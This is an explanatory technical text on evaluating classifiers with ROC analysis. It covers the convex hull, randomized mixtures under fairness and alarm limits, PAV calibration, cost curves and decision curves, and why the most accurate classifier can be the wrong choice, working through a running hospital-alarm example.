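These results can fail when there is more than one limit. They still hold if, from any permitted point below the hull, one can reach the hull by moving up, left or both without breaking any limit. Under a cap on the FPR, one can move straight up. Under a limit on alarms, one can move up and left along the limit's line, replacing false alarms with true positives one for one. That move also raises precision, so the results hold for the ward even with both a minimum precision and a maximum number of alarms.

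Provost and Fawcett point out that two limits can together allow an area below the hull but no point on the hull itself. This can happen if the limits forbid a system to do better, as some definitions of fairness do. Equalized odds, for example, requires a classifier to have the same TPR and the same FPR in every group of people. Suppose that a hospital has two groups of patients, and the best it can do for the second group is an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.55. The first group must then have the same two rates. If the five classifiers have their usual rates for the first group, the hull's TPR at an FPR of 0.10 is 0.60, so no point on the hull complies, but K does because it has exactly the required rates.

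A hospital without K could still reach that point by making a better system worse. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows that randomly changing a classifier's labels can produce any point in a four-cornered region of ROC space. The corners are the classifier, the same classifier with its labels reversed, and the two trivial policies of labeling everyone positive or everyone negative. Fairlearn implements a related method. In an example that groups hospital patients by race, it replaces the score about 45% of the time for patients recorded as Asian with a random label that has about a 51% chance of being positive. It does this 7% of the time for patients recorded as Caucasian. The documentation warns that this makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for another, which philosophers call "leveling down".

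Randomizing can reduce a classifier's error under a fairness rule. In a small example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), a classifier must label the same share of each group positive. The only non-random classifiers that comply label everyone positive or everyone negative, and each is wrong half the time. A randomized classifier can comply and be wrong only three-eighths of the time.

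### The 1998 experiments

Also in 1998, Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved in *Realisable Classifiers* that a system can reach every point between two classifiers by mixing them randomly, and tested whether this works on new data. They call the hull the "maximum realisable ROC" because it is the highest curve a system can achieve by mixing the available classifiers. In each of three experiments, they trained classifiers on one set of cases, used a second set to measure the ROC curves and compute the hull, and ran the mixtures on a third, unused set.

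The first experiment used artificial data with 5,000 cases in each set. The classes overlapped in several places along a single feature, so a simple linear model gave an ROC curve with large steps, and the hull passed well above the dents. On the unseen cases, the mixtures followed the predicted hull and beat the original curve. The mixtures' curve was slightly jagged, as expected from random choices.

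The second experiment used records of 7,200 patients tested for thyroid disease, with 3,800 for training, 1,700 for computing the hull and 1,700 held out for testing. Scott and colleagues trained two linear models, each on a single feature, and the two ROC curves crossed. In the third experiment, the task was to recognize grey soil in satellite images. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on five different sets of features, using 3,000 cases for training, 1,435 for computing the hull and 2,000 for testing. No set of features was best across the whole ROC graph. In both experiments, the mixtures again matched the predicted hull on the test cases.

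The experiments tested whether the corners, chosen on one sample, would keep their rates on another. The mixing result is arithmetic and did not need testing. The corners did keep their rates, although Scott and colleagues judged the match from plots and gave no numerical measure. The unseen cases came from the same datasets as the others, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the population changed.

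In *Parcel*, Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998) trace the idea of mixing to earlier work in game theory and to statistical tests, in which a random choice between two rules can give an error rate that neither rule has. They acknowledge that such random rules were not widely used in medical decisions, but defend them by quoting the statistician Berger, who wrote that they may be necessary when a contract fixes the probabilities of error.

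### Objections to random choice

The most obvious objection is that two people with identical records can get different results, and so can one person who is assessed twice. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, add that random classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that people can exploit them by trying again. A spammer facing a random filter that stops 99% of spam can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through. The mixture of J and L is much easier to beat, because a fraud that L catches and J misses would get through two times in three. Provost and Fawcett concede that a hybrid is harder to understand when it mixes two models than when it uses one.

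One way to remove the randomness is to label a case positive whenever the random classifier would do so more than half the time. For the mixture of J and L, this also removes the benefit of mixing, because the cases that only L flags have a one-in-three chance of a positive label. The rule makes all of them negative, so the system gives the same labels as J.

Cotter and colleagues recommend hashing instead. The system calculates a random-looking number from the case's details and uses it in place of the coin, so an identical case always gets the same label. They prove that the overall rates stay close to those of the random classifier, as long as no single case makes up a large share of the data. But a spammer can still add a space to the message and get a new number. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) gives examples in which a random classifier treats similar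 cases almost identically, while the hashed version gives any two of them different labels about half the time.

Wu and colleagues also consider drawing one random number and using it for every case. This treats similar cases as consistently as the random classifier did, but the overall rates vary more. If L flags everything that J flags, the single draw selects L for all cases with probability 1/3 and J for all cases otherwise. The FPR would still average 0.10, but each draw would give either 0.05 or 0.20, so a user with a 10% cap on the FPR would exceed it one time in three. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose a kind of hashing that tends to give similar cases the same number.

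Whether random choice is unfair depends partly on what people expect from a fair procedure. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept the result of a lottery if they think the lottery itself is fair. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that similar people can have very unequal chances. In the Fairlearn example, a woman just above the lower threshold has a 37% chance of a positive label, while a woman just below it has none. The paper's remedy is to make the probability change gradually with the score. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, instead limit the problem by choosing the mixture expected to change the fewest of the original classifier's decisions. On criminal justice and income data, their method approximately met several fairness requirements while changing few decisions.

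The mixture achieves its promised rates only on average, but so does K. If 900 negatives arrive each day and the system tosses the coin separately for each case, both K and the mixture will raise about 90 false alarms on an average day, with a standard deviation of 9, so either will exceed 90 on many days. Tossing the coin once a day would make the number vary much more, since the system would raise about 180 false alarms on the days it used L. If the limit is on total alarms and all the day's cases arrive together, staff can meet it exactly. They would pick 55 at random from the 165 cases that L flags and J does not, bringing the total to 150 alarms.

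In some uses these remedies will not be enough, and a law or a hospital's rules may forbid random choice. K is then the best of the five classifiers under a 10% cap, even though it lies below the hull, and the system finds 5 fewer of every 100 positives than it would by mixing. The ban also changes which classifiers are safe to discard. A user who cannot mix, and who may face a cap on the FPR, should keep every classifier that no other dominates, which in the running example means all but M.

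## What does the hull of a single scoring model show?

We can also draw the hull over the ROC curve of one scoring model, treating each threshold as a separate classifier. The hull then shows where the model ranks cases badly, and we can use its slopes to convert the model's scores into probabilities.

### Dents in the curve

Take ten test cases, sorted from the highest score to the lowest, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

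1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

There are four positives and six negatives, so the ROC curve goes up 1/4 for each positive and right 1/6 for each negative. The hull has corners at (0,0), (0, 0.5), (1/6, 0.75), (1/2, 1) and (1,1). The curve follows the hull's first and last edges but dips below each of the two edges in between.

The larger dent comes from cases 5 to 7, whose labels are 0, 0 and 1. Suppose a user has flagged the first four cases and has time to flag two of these three. Going by the scores, they would flag cases 5 and 6, which are both negative. Picking two at random would find the positive two times in three, so the model's ranking within this dent is worse than random. The smaller dent comes from cases 3 and 4, where a negative is ranked just ahead of a positive.

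According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), a curve has no dents if and only if the probability of being positive never falls as the score rises. Mathematicians call such a curve concave, but machine learning researchers usually call it convex. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that test data hardly ever meet this condition. One negative ranked just above a positive is enough to make a dent, so a dent can come from a real fault in the model or from chance in the sample.

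The hull replaces each dent with a straight line. Tied scores also give a straight line, so the hull is the ROC curve that the model would have if it gave every case in a dent the same score. Choosing at random between the thresholds at the two ends of the dent gives the same line. In the example, the original scores rank the positive above the negative in 20 of the 24 positive-negative pairs. Tying the scores in each dent raises this to 21.5, counting a tie as half.

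### Pooling adjacent violators

Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) proved in *PAV and the ROC convex hull* that tying the scores in this way is the same as a standard method of calibration. A model is calibrated if we can read its scores as probabilities, so that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Naive Bayes, for example, tends to give biased probabilities because it assumes that the features of a case are independent.

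Isotonic regression calibrates a model by replacing each score with a probability, under the constraint that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all assignments that meet this constraint, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts that averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the labels. The same assignment is also the best under any other proper scoring rule, which is a measure that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

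The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, or PAV, finds this assignment:

1. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest. Put each case in its own group, with a probability of 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative.
2. Look for two neighboring groups that violate the constraint, meaning that the lower-scored group has the higher probability.
3. Pool the two groups into one, and give every case in it the group's share of positives as its probability.
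4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no violations left.

For the ten cases, this takes three poolings:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool 5 with 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

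The third pooling is needed because the second creates a new violation between case 5, at 0, and the group below it, at 1/2. The order of the poolings doesn't affect the result.

The pooled groups are the same cases that the hull ties. To see why, consider the line segment that a group of tied cases adds to the ROC curve:

slope = (positives in the group ÷ all positives) ÷ (negatives in the group ÷ all negatives)

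The total numbers of positives and negatives are the same for every group, so a segment is steeper than its neighbor exactly when its group has a larger share of positives. PAV pools two groups when the lower-scored one has the larger share. The hull algorithm removes the point between two segments when the second is steeper. Both algorithms therefore merge the same groups and produce the same result.

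Pooling usually leaves far fewer groups than cases. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues showed in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) that pooling n cases produces at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) distinct probabilities. Their exact formula gives a maximum of 5 for ten cases and 89 for a thousand. Because of the equivalence, the same limit applies to the number of edges on the hull of one model's curve.

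### From slopes to probabilities

Rearranging the formula for the slope gives the odds in each group, meaning the number of positives for each negative:

odds = slope × (all positives ÷ all negatives)

The probability is then odds ÷ (1 + odds). In the example, all positives ÷ all negatives is 4/6, so:

| Cases | Positives | Negatives | Slope of hull edge | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
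| 1–2 | 2 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5–7 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 8–10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the probabilities that PAV found. Anyone who has the hull and the class proportions can calculate the calibrated probabilities, and anyone who has the calibrated probabilities and the size of each group can draw the hull. (The 1 and the 0 come from two and three cases, so nobody should take them as certainties.)

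The two also lead to the same decisions. With calibrated probabilities, a user should flag a case when its odds are greater than the cost of a false positive ÷ the cost of a false negative. Dividing both sides by (all positives ÷ all negatives) gives the equivalent rule of flagging a case when its hull edge is steeper than m. If a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, the odds must exceed 1/3, and m is (1 × 6) ÷ (3 × 4) = 0.5. Under either rule, the user flags cases 1 to 7.

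When class proportions change, the hull's slopes stay the same as long as each threshold keeps its TPR and FPR, so there is no need to run PAV again. Suppose the ten cases came from a sample with extra positives, and only 10% of cases in actual use are positive. The group with a slope of 1.5 then has odds of 1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6, or a probability of 1/7 instead of 1/2.

The formula can also apply to separate classifiers if one flags every case that the other flags. If L flags everything that J flags, and 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, the cases that only L flags are 30 positives and 135 negatives, so their odds of being positive are 2/9. The edge from J to L has a slope of 2, and 2 × 100/900 is also 2/9. If J flags some cases that L does not, the edge no longer corresponds to a group of cases, so its slope doesn't give the odds for any particular group. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil's proof covers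 a single model, where a lower threshold flags everything that a higher one does.

They also draw the corollary that, for any model and dataset, a single order-preserving change to the scores gives the best Brier score, the largest area under the ROC curve and the lowest cost under every operating condition. This holds only for the data used to make the change, and pooling can make performance worse on new cases.

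Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, measured this harm on seven image classifiers, fitting the probabilities on one set of images and testing them on another. He split the Brier score into a part for miscalibration and a part for discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate the classes. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, isotonic regression for each class separately cut miscalibration by nearly half. But it also lost about 4% of the discrimination, probably because pooling discards the order of the cases within each group, some of which was useful. The overall score was slightly worse than with the original probabilities. When Resin joined the middles of the groups with sloping lines instead of using flat steps, the discrimination returned and the overall score was better than with the original probabilities.

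Rossellini and colleagues used their limit on the number of groups to prove that isotonic regression's calibration error on new cases from the same population shrinks toward zero as n, the number of cases used for fitting, grows. The proof requires no other assumption about how scores relate to labels. The guaranteed rate is slow, roughly n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many cases.

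### The hull as an estimate of the true curve

Statisticians reached the same construction by estimating the true ROC curve. Lloyd (2002), in *Estimation of a convex ROC curve*, assumed that the true curve has no dents and looked for the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the dent-free curve that makes the observed data most probable. His method begins with PAV. Lim and Won (2012), in *ROC convex hull and nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation*, showed that this method produces the ROC convex hull.

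Provost and Fawcett used the hull to describe what a user can achieve with the available classifiers, whether or not the dents in their ROC curves are real. Lloyd instead treats all the dents as noise and the hull as the best estimate of the true curve.

That assumption is reasonable for some scores. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, apply it to radiologists who rated how likely spots on breast X-rays were to be cancer, on a scale from one to ten. Some of the radiologists' curves had dents. Taken literally, a dent would mean that a radiologist systematically gave cancers lower ratings than harmless spots over part of the scale. Tcheuko and Samuelson think this is implausible because a radiologist who can't tell the difference would guess. They attribute the dents to the small number of cases. In their simulations, the area under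 the hull was necessarily larger than the area under the raw curve, but it varied less from sample to sample.

There is no such guarantee for a model's scores. For example, the dents in the linear model's curve in Scott, Niranjan and Prager's first experiment were real.

In September 2026, Pic and colleagues recommended applying PAV before any comparison of ROC curves for weather forecasts. Two forecasts' raw curves can cross even when one hull is above the other everywhere, so comparing raw curves can miss that one forecast is better for every user. PAV also helps combine curves from different places, where the same raw score can mean different things. If forecasters convert the scores at each location into calibrated probabilities and then apply the same probability threshold everywhere, the combined curve has no dents.

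### Pooling a dent or reversing it

If a model ranks examples within some range of scores worse than chance, tying those scores discards the ranking in that range. In 2005, Peter Flach and Shaomin Wu proposed reversing it instead. This is the same idea as reversing the labels of a classifier that lies below the diagonal, applied to only part of the curve. Reversal rotates that part by half a turn around the midpoint of the hull edge above it, so the dent below the edge becomes a bump above it.

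In the example, reversing the order of cases 3 and 4 and of cases 5 to 7 changes the label sequence to 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The positive now comes first in 23 of the 24 pairs, compared with 21.5 after pooling and 20 originally. The new curve goes above the old hull, which pooling cannot do.

But this improvement may not carry over to new cases. If the model ranked cases 5 to 7 at random, the one positive among them would still come last a third of the time. Suppose that, among new cases with scores in this range, a random positive scores higher than a random negative with probability q. Keeping the model's ranking puts the positive first with probability q, reversing it does so with probability 1 − q, and pooling gives 1/2 whatever q is. If q is 0.7 and the dent arose by chance, reversing lowers this probability to 0.3, while pooling lowers it only to 0.5.

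Reversal is therefore worth trying when the dent covers many cases, reappears in separate data, and has a plausible cause. For example, a model might use body temperature to score patients for serious infection, assuming that hotter patients are sicker. Some very sick patients have unusually low temperatures, so the bottom of the ranking would contain a higher proportion of positives than the normal range just above it. Reversing the ranking across the low and normal temperatures would place the coldest patients ahead of those with normal temperatures.

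Pooling is never the best of the three options for ranking if the user knows q. It is useful when q is unknown, because it limits the possible loss, and when the user needs probabilities that never fall as the score rises. On the measured data, pooling also leaves the lowest expected cost of the original ranking unchanged, because the best threshold is at a corner of the hull and pooling does not move the corners.

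## Would a plot of expected cost show the same thing more clearly?

An ROC graph contains the information needed to find the classifier with the lowest expected cost, but the user has to compare slopes, which are hard to judge by eye, and neither axis shows the cost. In *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000), Drummond and Holte proposed plotting expected cost against the operating condition instead, and called the result a cost curve. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Flores, Smith and colleagues trace similar plots back to weather forecasting research by Thompson and Brier and by Murphy.

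### The two axes

The horizontal axis combines the error costs and class proportions into one number between 0 and 1:

x = 1 ÷ (1 + m) = (share of positives × cost of a false negative) ÷ (share of positives × cost of a false negative + share of negatives × cost of a false positive)

If a classifier got every case wrong, x would be the share of the total cost that came from misses. At x = 0 only false alarms matter, and at x = 1 only misses do. (Ratigan and Cowen's t is 1 − x.)

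The vertical axis is the normalized expected cost, which is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every case wrong:

normalized expected cost = (1 − TPR) × x + FPR × (1 − x)

The normalized cost is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that is always wrong. If both types of error cost the same, x is the share of positives and the normalized cost is the error rate.

For a classifier with fixed rates, this formula gives a straight line. Its height is FPR at the left edge and 1 − TPR at the right edge, so we can draw it by joining those two points. The table below gives the heights of the lines in the running example. The three middle columns correspond to the conditions in the earlier table of total costs, where 1% of cases were positive and a miss cost 20, 100 or 500.

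| Choice | x = 0 | x = 0.168 (m = 4.95) | x = 0.503 (m = 0.99) | x = 0.835 (m = 0.198) | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | **0** | 0.168 | 0.503 | 0.835 | 1 |
| J | 0.05 | **0.126** | 0.276 | 0.426 | 0.50 |
| K | 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.276 | 0.392 | 0.45 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.200 | **0.200** | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.30 | 0.292 | 0.275 | 0.258 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.424 | 0.274 | **0.124** | 0.05 |
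| Always alarm | 1 | 0.832 | 0.497 | 0.165 | **0** |

When a miss costs 20, for example, J's total cost is 1,495. Getting all 10,000 cases wrong would cost 11,900, so J's normalized cost is 1,495 ÷ 11,900, or about 0.126.

### From the hull to the lower envelope

The lowest line at each x belongs to the choice with the lowest expected cost there, and these lowest stretches form the lower envelope. In the example, the envelope follows the never-alarm line up to x = 0.091, then J up to 0.333, L up to 0.667, Q up to 0.909 and the always-alarm line after that. These four values of x come from the slopes of the hull's edges, which are 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1.

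The match is exact because each point in ROC space corresponds to a line in the cost plot, and each line in ROC space corresponds to a point. An ROC line with slope S that crosses the vertical axis at height T becomes the point with x = 1 ÷ (1 + S) and a normalized cost of (1 − T) × x. For example, J, K, M and Q lie on an ROC line with slope 1 that crosses the vertical axis at 0.45, so their cost lines all cross at x = 0.5 and a normalized cost of 0.275. Each corner of the hull becomes a straight segment of the envelope, and each edge becomes a corner.

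K and M are not on the hull, and their lines never reach the envelope. M's line is above L's everywhere, while K's is below L's on the left and below J's on the right.

Drummond and Holte give a real example with two classifiers trained on Japanese credit applications, where approved applications are the positives. One classifier, 1R, uses a rule based on a single feature, and the other, C4.5, is a decision tree. Their cost lines cross at x = 0.445. If both kinds of error cost the same, C4.5 makes fewer errors when less than 44.5% of applications are positive, and 1R makes fewer above that.

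The share of positives in the dataset is also 44.5%. A researcher who compared error rates on that mix would find a tie, even though one classifier is better at lower shares of positives and the other at higher shares. Drummond and Holte point out that the mix may not reflect real applicants, since a similar German dataset has 70% positives. If the errors have different costs, the lines stay the same and only the meaning of the axes changes. With 20% positives, for example, the one-rule classifier has the lower expected cost when a miss costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a false alarm.

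### Seven questions

Drummond and Holte list seven questions that they say researchers can't answer by looking at an ROC plot:

1. What is a classifier's expected cost under a given operating condition?
2. Under which conditions does it beat the two trivial policies?
3. Under which conditions does one classifier beat another?
4. How large is the difference between them?
5. What is the average performance over several tests of the same classifier?
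6. What is the 90% confidence interval for its performance?
7. Under which conditions is the difference between two classifiers statistically significant?

The height of a classifier's line on a cost plot is its expected cost. Drummond and Holte's *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)* gives the example of naive Bayes on a dataset of sonar readings. The classifier's ROC curve is well above the diagonal, which looks good, but the cost plot shows an error rate of roughly 30% when the classes are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same.

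An ROC plot can give the same number with some extra drawing. In a method credited to Peter Flach, we draw the iso-performance line through the classifier's point and extend it to the diagonal from (0,1) to (1,0). The FPR where they meet is the normalized expected cost. For J at m = 4.95, this FPR is 0.126, as expected. But we need a new line for every condition.

**Comparison with the trivial policies.** A classifier is worth using where its line is below both trivial lines. For L, this is between x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment on decision trees with cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. At 5:1 and 10:1, a trivial policy had a lower expected cost than any of the trees, which is easy to miss in a table of results.

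A plot of expected cost shows which classifier is better and by how much. Two classifiers are equally good where their cost curves cross, so the crossing shows when to switch from one to the other. In an ROC plot, the switch comes at the slope of a line that touches both curves. That slope is harder to see, and the point where the ROC curves cross gives little information about it.

The vertical gap between two cost curves is the difference in normalized cost between the classifiers. In the earlier sensitivity analysis, m ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so x is between 0.625 and 0.862. L's normalized cost is 0.200 throughout this range, while Q's is 0.219 at x = 0.625 and 0.112 at x = 0.862.

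Equal gaps at different values of x can represent different amounts of money, because the cost of getting everything wrong also changes. In the table above, J's height of 0.126 at x = 0.168 is almost the same as Q's 0.124 at x = 0.835, but J's total cost is 1,495 and Q's is 7,450.

Researchers often test a classifier on several samples and average the results, for example by taking the mean TPR of the ROC curves at each FPR. Drummond and Holte show that the cost of the resulting curve is not the average of the individual costs. In their example, one test gives the point (0.04, 0.40) and the other gives (0.30, 0.80). At x = 0.394, both have a normalized cost of 0.261, so the average should also be 0.261, but the best point on the averaged ROC curve has a normalized cost of 0.307. Averaging the cost curves at each x gives the right answer because it compares the two tests under the same operating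 condition. Averaging at each FPR is still appropriate for a user who chooses a threshold by its FPR.

Drummond and Holte compute confidence intervals for a cost line with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples based on the original data. In their example, a classifier correctly labels 16 of 20 positives and 6 of 10 negatives. Each new sample has 20 positives, each with an 80% chance of a correct label, and 10 negatives, each with a 60% chance. The numbers of positives and negatives stay fixed because the user will supply the real class proportions later. Each sample gives new true and false positive rates, and so a new cost line. After 100 samples, the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest lines at each x mark a 90% confidence interval. Drummond and Holte usually draw at least 500 samples.

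The interval's width depends on the operating condition. In this example, the standard deviation of the normalized cost is about 0.155 at the left edge, where it depends only on the 10 negatives, and 0.089 at the right edge. It falls to a minimum of about 0.077 at x = 0.75 because errors in the two rates partly average out.

Two classifiers can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, because they often make mistakes on the same cases. Drummond and Holte therefore resample the pairs of labels that the two classifiers give to each case, and subtract one classifier's cost line from the other's. The difference is significant wherever its confidence interval excludes zero. In one of their examples, the difference is significant only when x is above 0.7.

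### Is the lower envelope too optimistic?

The lower envelope assumes that a user always chooses the best threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, object that the best threshold on one sample may not be the best on another. This objection also applies to the ROC convex hull, so it isn't a reason to prefer the hull.

A Brier curve plots the expected cost when the user treats the model's scores as probabilities and sets the threshold from the error costs. It is made of pieces of the same cost lines as the lower envelope, but it can jump from one line to another. On the same data it is never below the lower envelope, and the gap between them is the cost of poor calibration.

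This gap can be large. For naive Bayes on the sonar data, Drummond and Holte found that setting the threshold to match the operating condition was close to optimal only around x = 0.45. Below 0.2 and above 0.7, doing so was considerably worse than a trivial policy. On another dataset, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues improved a naive Bayes model's Brier curve by calibrating the model with PAV, described in the previous section. They fitted PAV on the training cases, and a clear gap remained between 0.2 and 0.4 on the test cases.

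How the user chooses a threshold can also change which classifiers are safe to discard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a classifier below the ROC hull may still be useful if the user sets thresholds from the scores. The hull's guarantee applies only when the user can choose the best available threshold.

### What ROC plots do better

A cost plot shows expected cost, while an ROC plot doesn't commit the user to any one measure. This matters to a user who, for example, wants to maximize the geometric mean of TPR and 1 − FPR or must keep false alarms within a limit.

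On an ROC plot, a user with a cap on the FPR can read the TPR from the hull directly above the cap. A cost plot requires more steps. For a cap of 0.10, we mark a height of 0.10 on the left edge, between J's 0.05 and L's 0.20. We then draw a line from the mark through the point where J and L cross, at x = 0.333 and a height of 0.20. The line reaches the right edge at 0.40, so the TPR is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. This line represents the same mixture of J and L as before.

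A limit on the total number of alarms is more awkward to show in a cost plot. In the hospital ward with 100 positives, 900 negatives and a limit of 150 alarms, the limit is an ROC line with a slope of −9. The corresponding point in the cost plot has x = 1 ÷ (1 − 9) = −0.125, which is outside the normal range. We can extend the lines for J and L to the left and get the right answer, but if the two classes were equally common, the point would be infinitely far away. Drummond and Holte agree that ROC plots are much better for this purpose.

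ROC plots also show how well a model ranks cases. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) point out in *Technical Note* that the lower envelope in a cost plot corresponds to the convex hull, not to the original ROC curve. Points in a dent in the curve become lines above the envelope, so the envelope alone doesn't show where the ranking went wrong.

### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers usually use a related plot called a decision curve. It shows a model's net benefit at different threshold probabilities, where the threshold is the predicted risk at which a doctor would be undecided about treating a patient. In the notation used here:

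net benefit = share of positives × (TPR − m × FPR)

The part in parentheses is the height at which the iso-performance line crosses the vertical axis of the ROC graph. For J, with 1% positives and a miss that costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the net benefit is about 0.0025, which is equivalent to catching 25 positives in every 10,000 cases with no false alarms.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a decision curve contains the same information as a Brier curve. At any threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest cost. But the two plots use different scales, so they can make different models look better over a range of thresholds. Net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant, while the Brier curve holds the sum of the two error costs constant. Millard and colleagues recommend working out how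 the real costs change instead of relying on either assumption.

### Which plot to use

Drummond and Holte claim that cost curves are better than ROC curves "for most purposes". Their examples support this for users who want to minimize expected cost. If several classifiers are on the hull, these users can easily see from a cost plot where to switch between them and how much a wrong choice would add to expected cost.

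It is less convincing as a general claim. All seven questions are about expected cost or error rate, which favors a plot with expected cost on its vertical axis. Drummond and Holte also argue from examples and don't test whether people read one plot more accurately than the other. In their 2000 paper, they said there was no need to choose between the two because each is easy to convert to the other. That is still right for finding the potentially optimal classifiers, since both plots give the same list.

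Some applications need both an ROC plot and cost curves. Holte and Drummond's *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves* describes a study by Chen, Lemmond and Hanley on detecting hidden signals. The detector needed an extremely low FPR and a TPR of at least 50%, which the researchers could check on an ROC plot. A false alarm cost at least 100 times as much as a miss, so they used cost curves to compare expected costs.

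## Why can the most accurate classifier be the wrong choice?

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, has long been the usual measure for comparing classifiers. It counts a miss and a false alarm equally and weights each class by its share of the test set. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore the same as ranking them by expected cost under one set of error costs and class proportions, which may differ from the user's.

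### One fixed slope

When both kinds of error cost the same, the costs cancel out of the formula for m. For accuracy on a test set, this leaves:

m = negatives in the test set ÷ positives in the test set

This table gives the accuracy of the five classifiers and the two trivial policies on three mixes of cases.

| Choice | 50% positives (m = 1) | 10% positives (m = 9) | 1% positives (m = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
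| Never alarm | 50% | 90% | **99%** |
| J | 72.5% | **90.5%** | 94.55% |
| K | 72.5% | 86.5% | 89.65% |
| L | **80%** | 80% | 80% |
| M | 72.5% | 70.5% | 70.05% |
| Q | 72.5% | 54.5% | 50.45% |
| Always alarm | 50% | 10% | 1% |

When the classes are equally common, J, K, M and Q all have an accuracy of 72.5%, because they lie on the same line of slope 1 in ROC space. But J and Q each have the lowest expected cost under some conditions, K never does, and L dominates M. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which of the four to keep.

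When 1% of cases are positive, a policy of never raising an alarm is 99% accurate and J is 94.55% accurate. On 10,000 cases, the policy makes 100 errors and J makes 545. But if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, J's errors cost as much as 1,495 false alarms, while the policy's errors cost as much as 2,000. If a miss costs 500 times as much, the ranking by cost is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Never raising an alarm then has the highest cost, and Q has the lowest, although only the policy of always raising an alarm is less accurate than Q.

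Provost and Fawcett give a more extreme case, with 999 negatives for every positive. Labelling everything negative is then 99.9% accurate, and a learning algorithm may struggle to beat it. They also find it hard to imagine a use in which both kinds of error would be equally bad. For example, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

The most accurate classifier can be the wrong choice even when it is tested on the right mix of cases. Provost and Fawcett describe two scenarios that both have five negatives for every positive, so a classifier's accuracy is the same in both. In the first, the two errors cost the same, so m is 5. In the second, a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, so m is 1/5. In the running example, J is the most accurate at 87.5% and is the right choice in the first scenario. In the second, the right choice is Q, whose accuracy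 is only 57.5%. Q makes more than three times as many errors as J, but in total they cost less than a third as much.

The most accurate classifier can still be the right choice. L is the most accurate on a balanced test set, and it also has the lowest cost for any m between 0.5 and 2. Choosing L for its accuracy would be wrong only if the real m were less than half or more than double the test set's. Finding this range requires the slopes of the hull.

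### Two studies from the 1990s

Two studies from the 1990s suggest that it was uncommon for one learning algorithm to have the highest ROC curve throughout. If one usually did, none of this would matter much, because its curve would contain the best choice for every m and the user would only have to set the threshold.

Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compared six learning algorithms on six medical datasets. The tasks were to recognize abnormal cervical cells, breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease (in two datasets, from Cleveland and Hungary), and to predict heavy bleeding after heart surgery. He tested nine classifiers, because he tried one neural network in three sizes and one kind of decision tree with two pruning methods. He trained each classifier on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, and did this ten times, holding out a different tenth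 each time. He varied the thresholds or error costs to get 7 to 15 points for each ROC curve.

Bradley published ROC curves in a study comparing accuracy with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive higher than a random negative. Provost and Fawcett later examined those curves and found that no algorithm had the highest curve throughout on any of the six datasets.

His results for heart surgery also show that accuracy can be a poor measure of a classifier. He counted the 25% of patients who lost the most blood as positives, so a classifier that never predicted heavy bleeding would have been about 75% accurate. Five of the nine classifiers were less accurate than that. One of them, a C4.5 decision tree, was 71.7% accurate but ranked a random positive above a random negative only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Bradley explains that pruning had left a tree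 that rarely predicted heavy bleeding. The other four ranked patients better than chance, so they may have been useful despite their low accuracy, just as J is useful in a population where never raising an alarm is 99% accurate.

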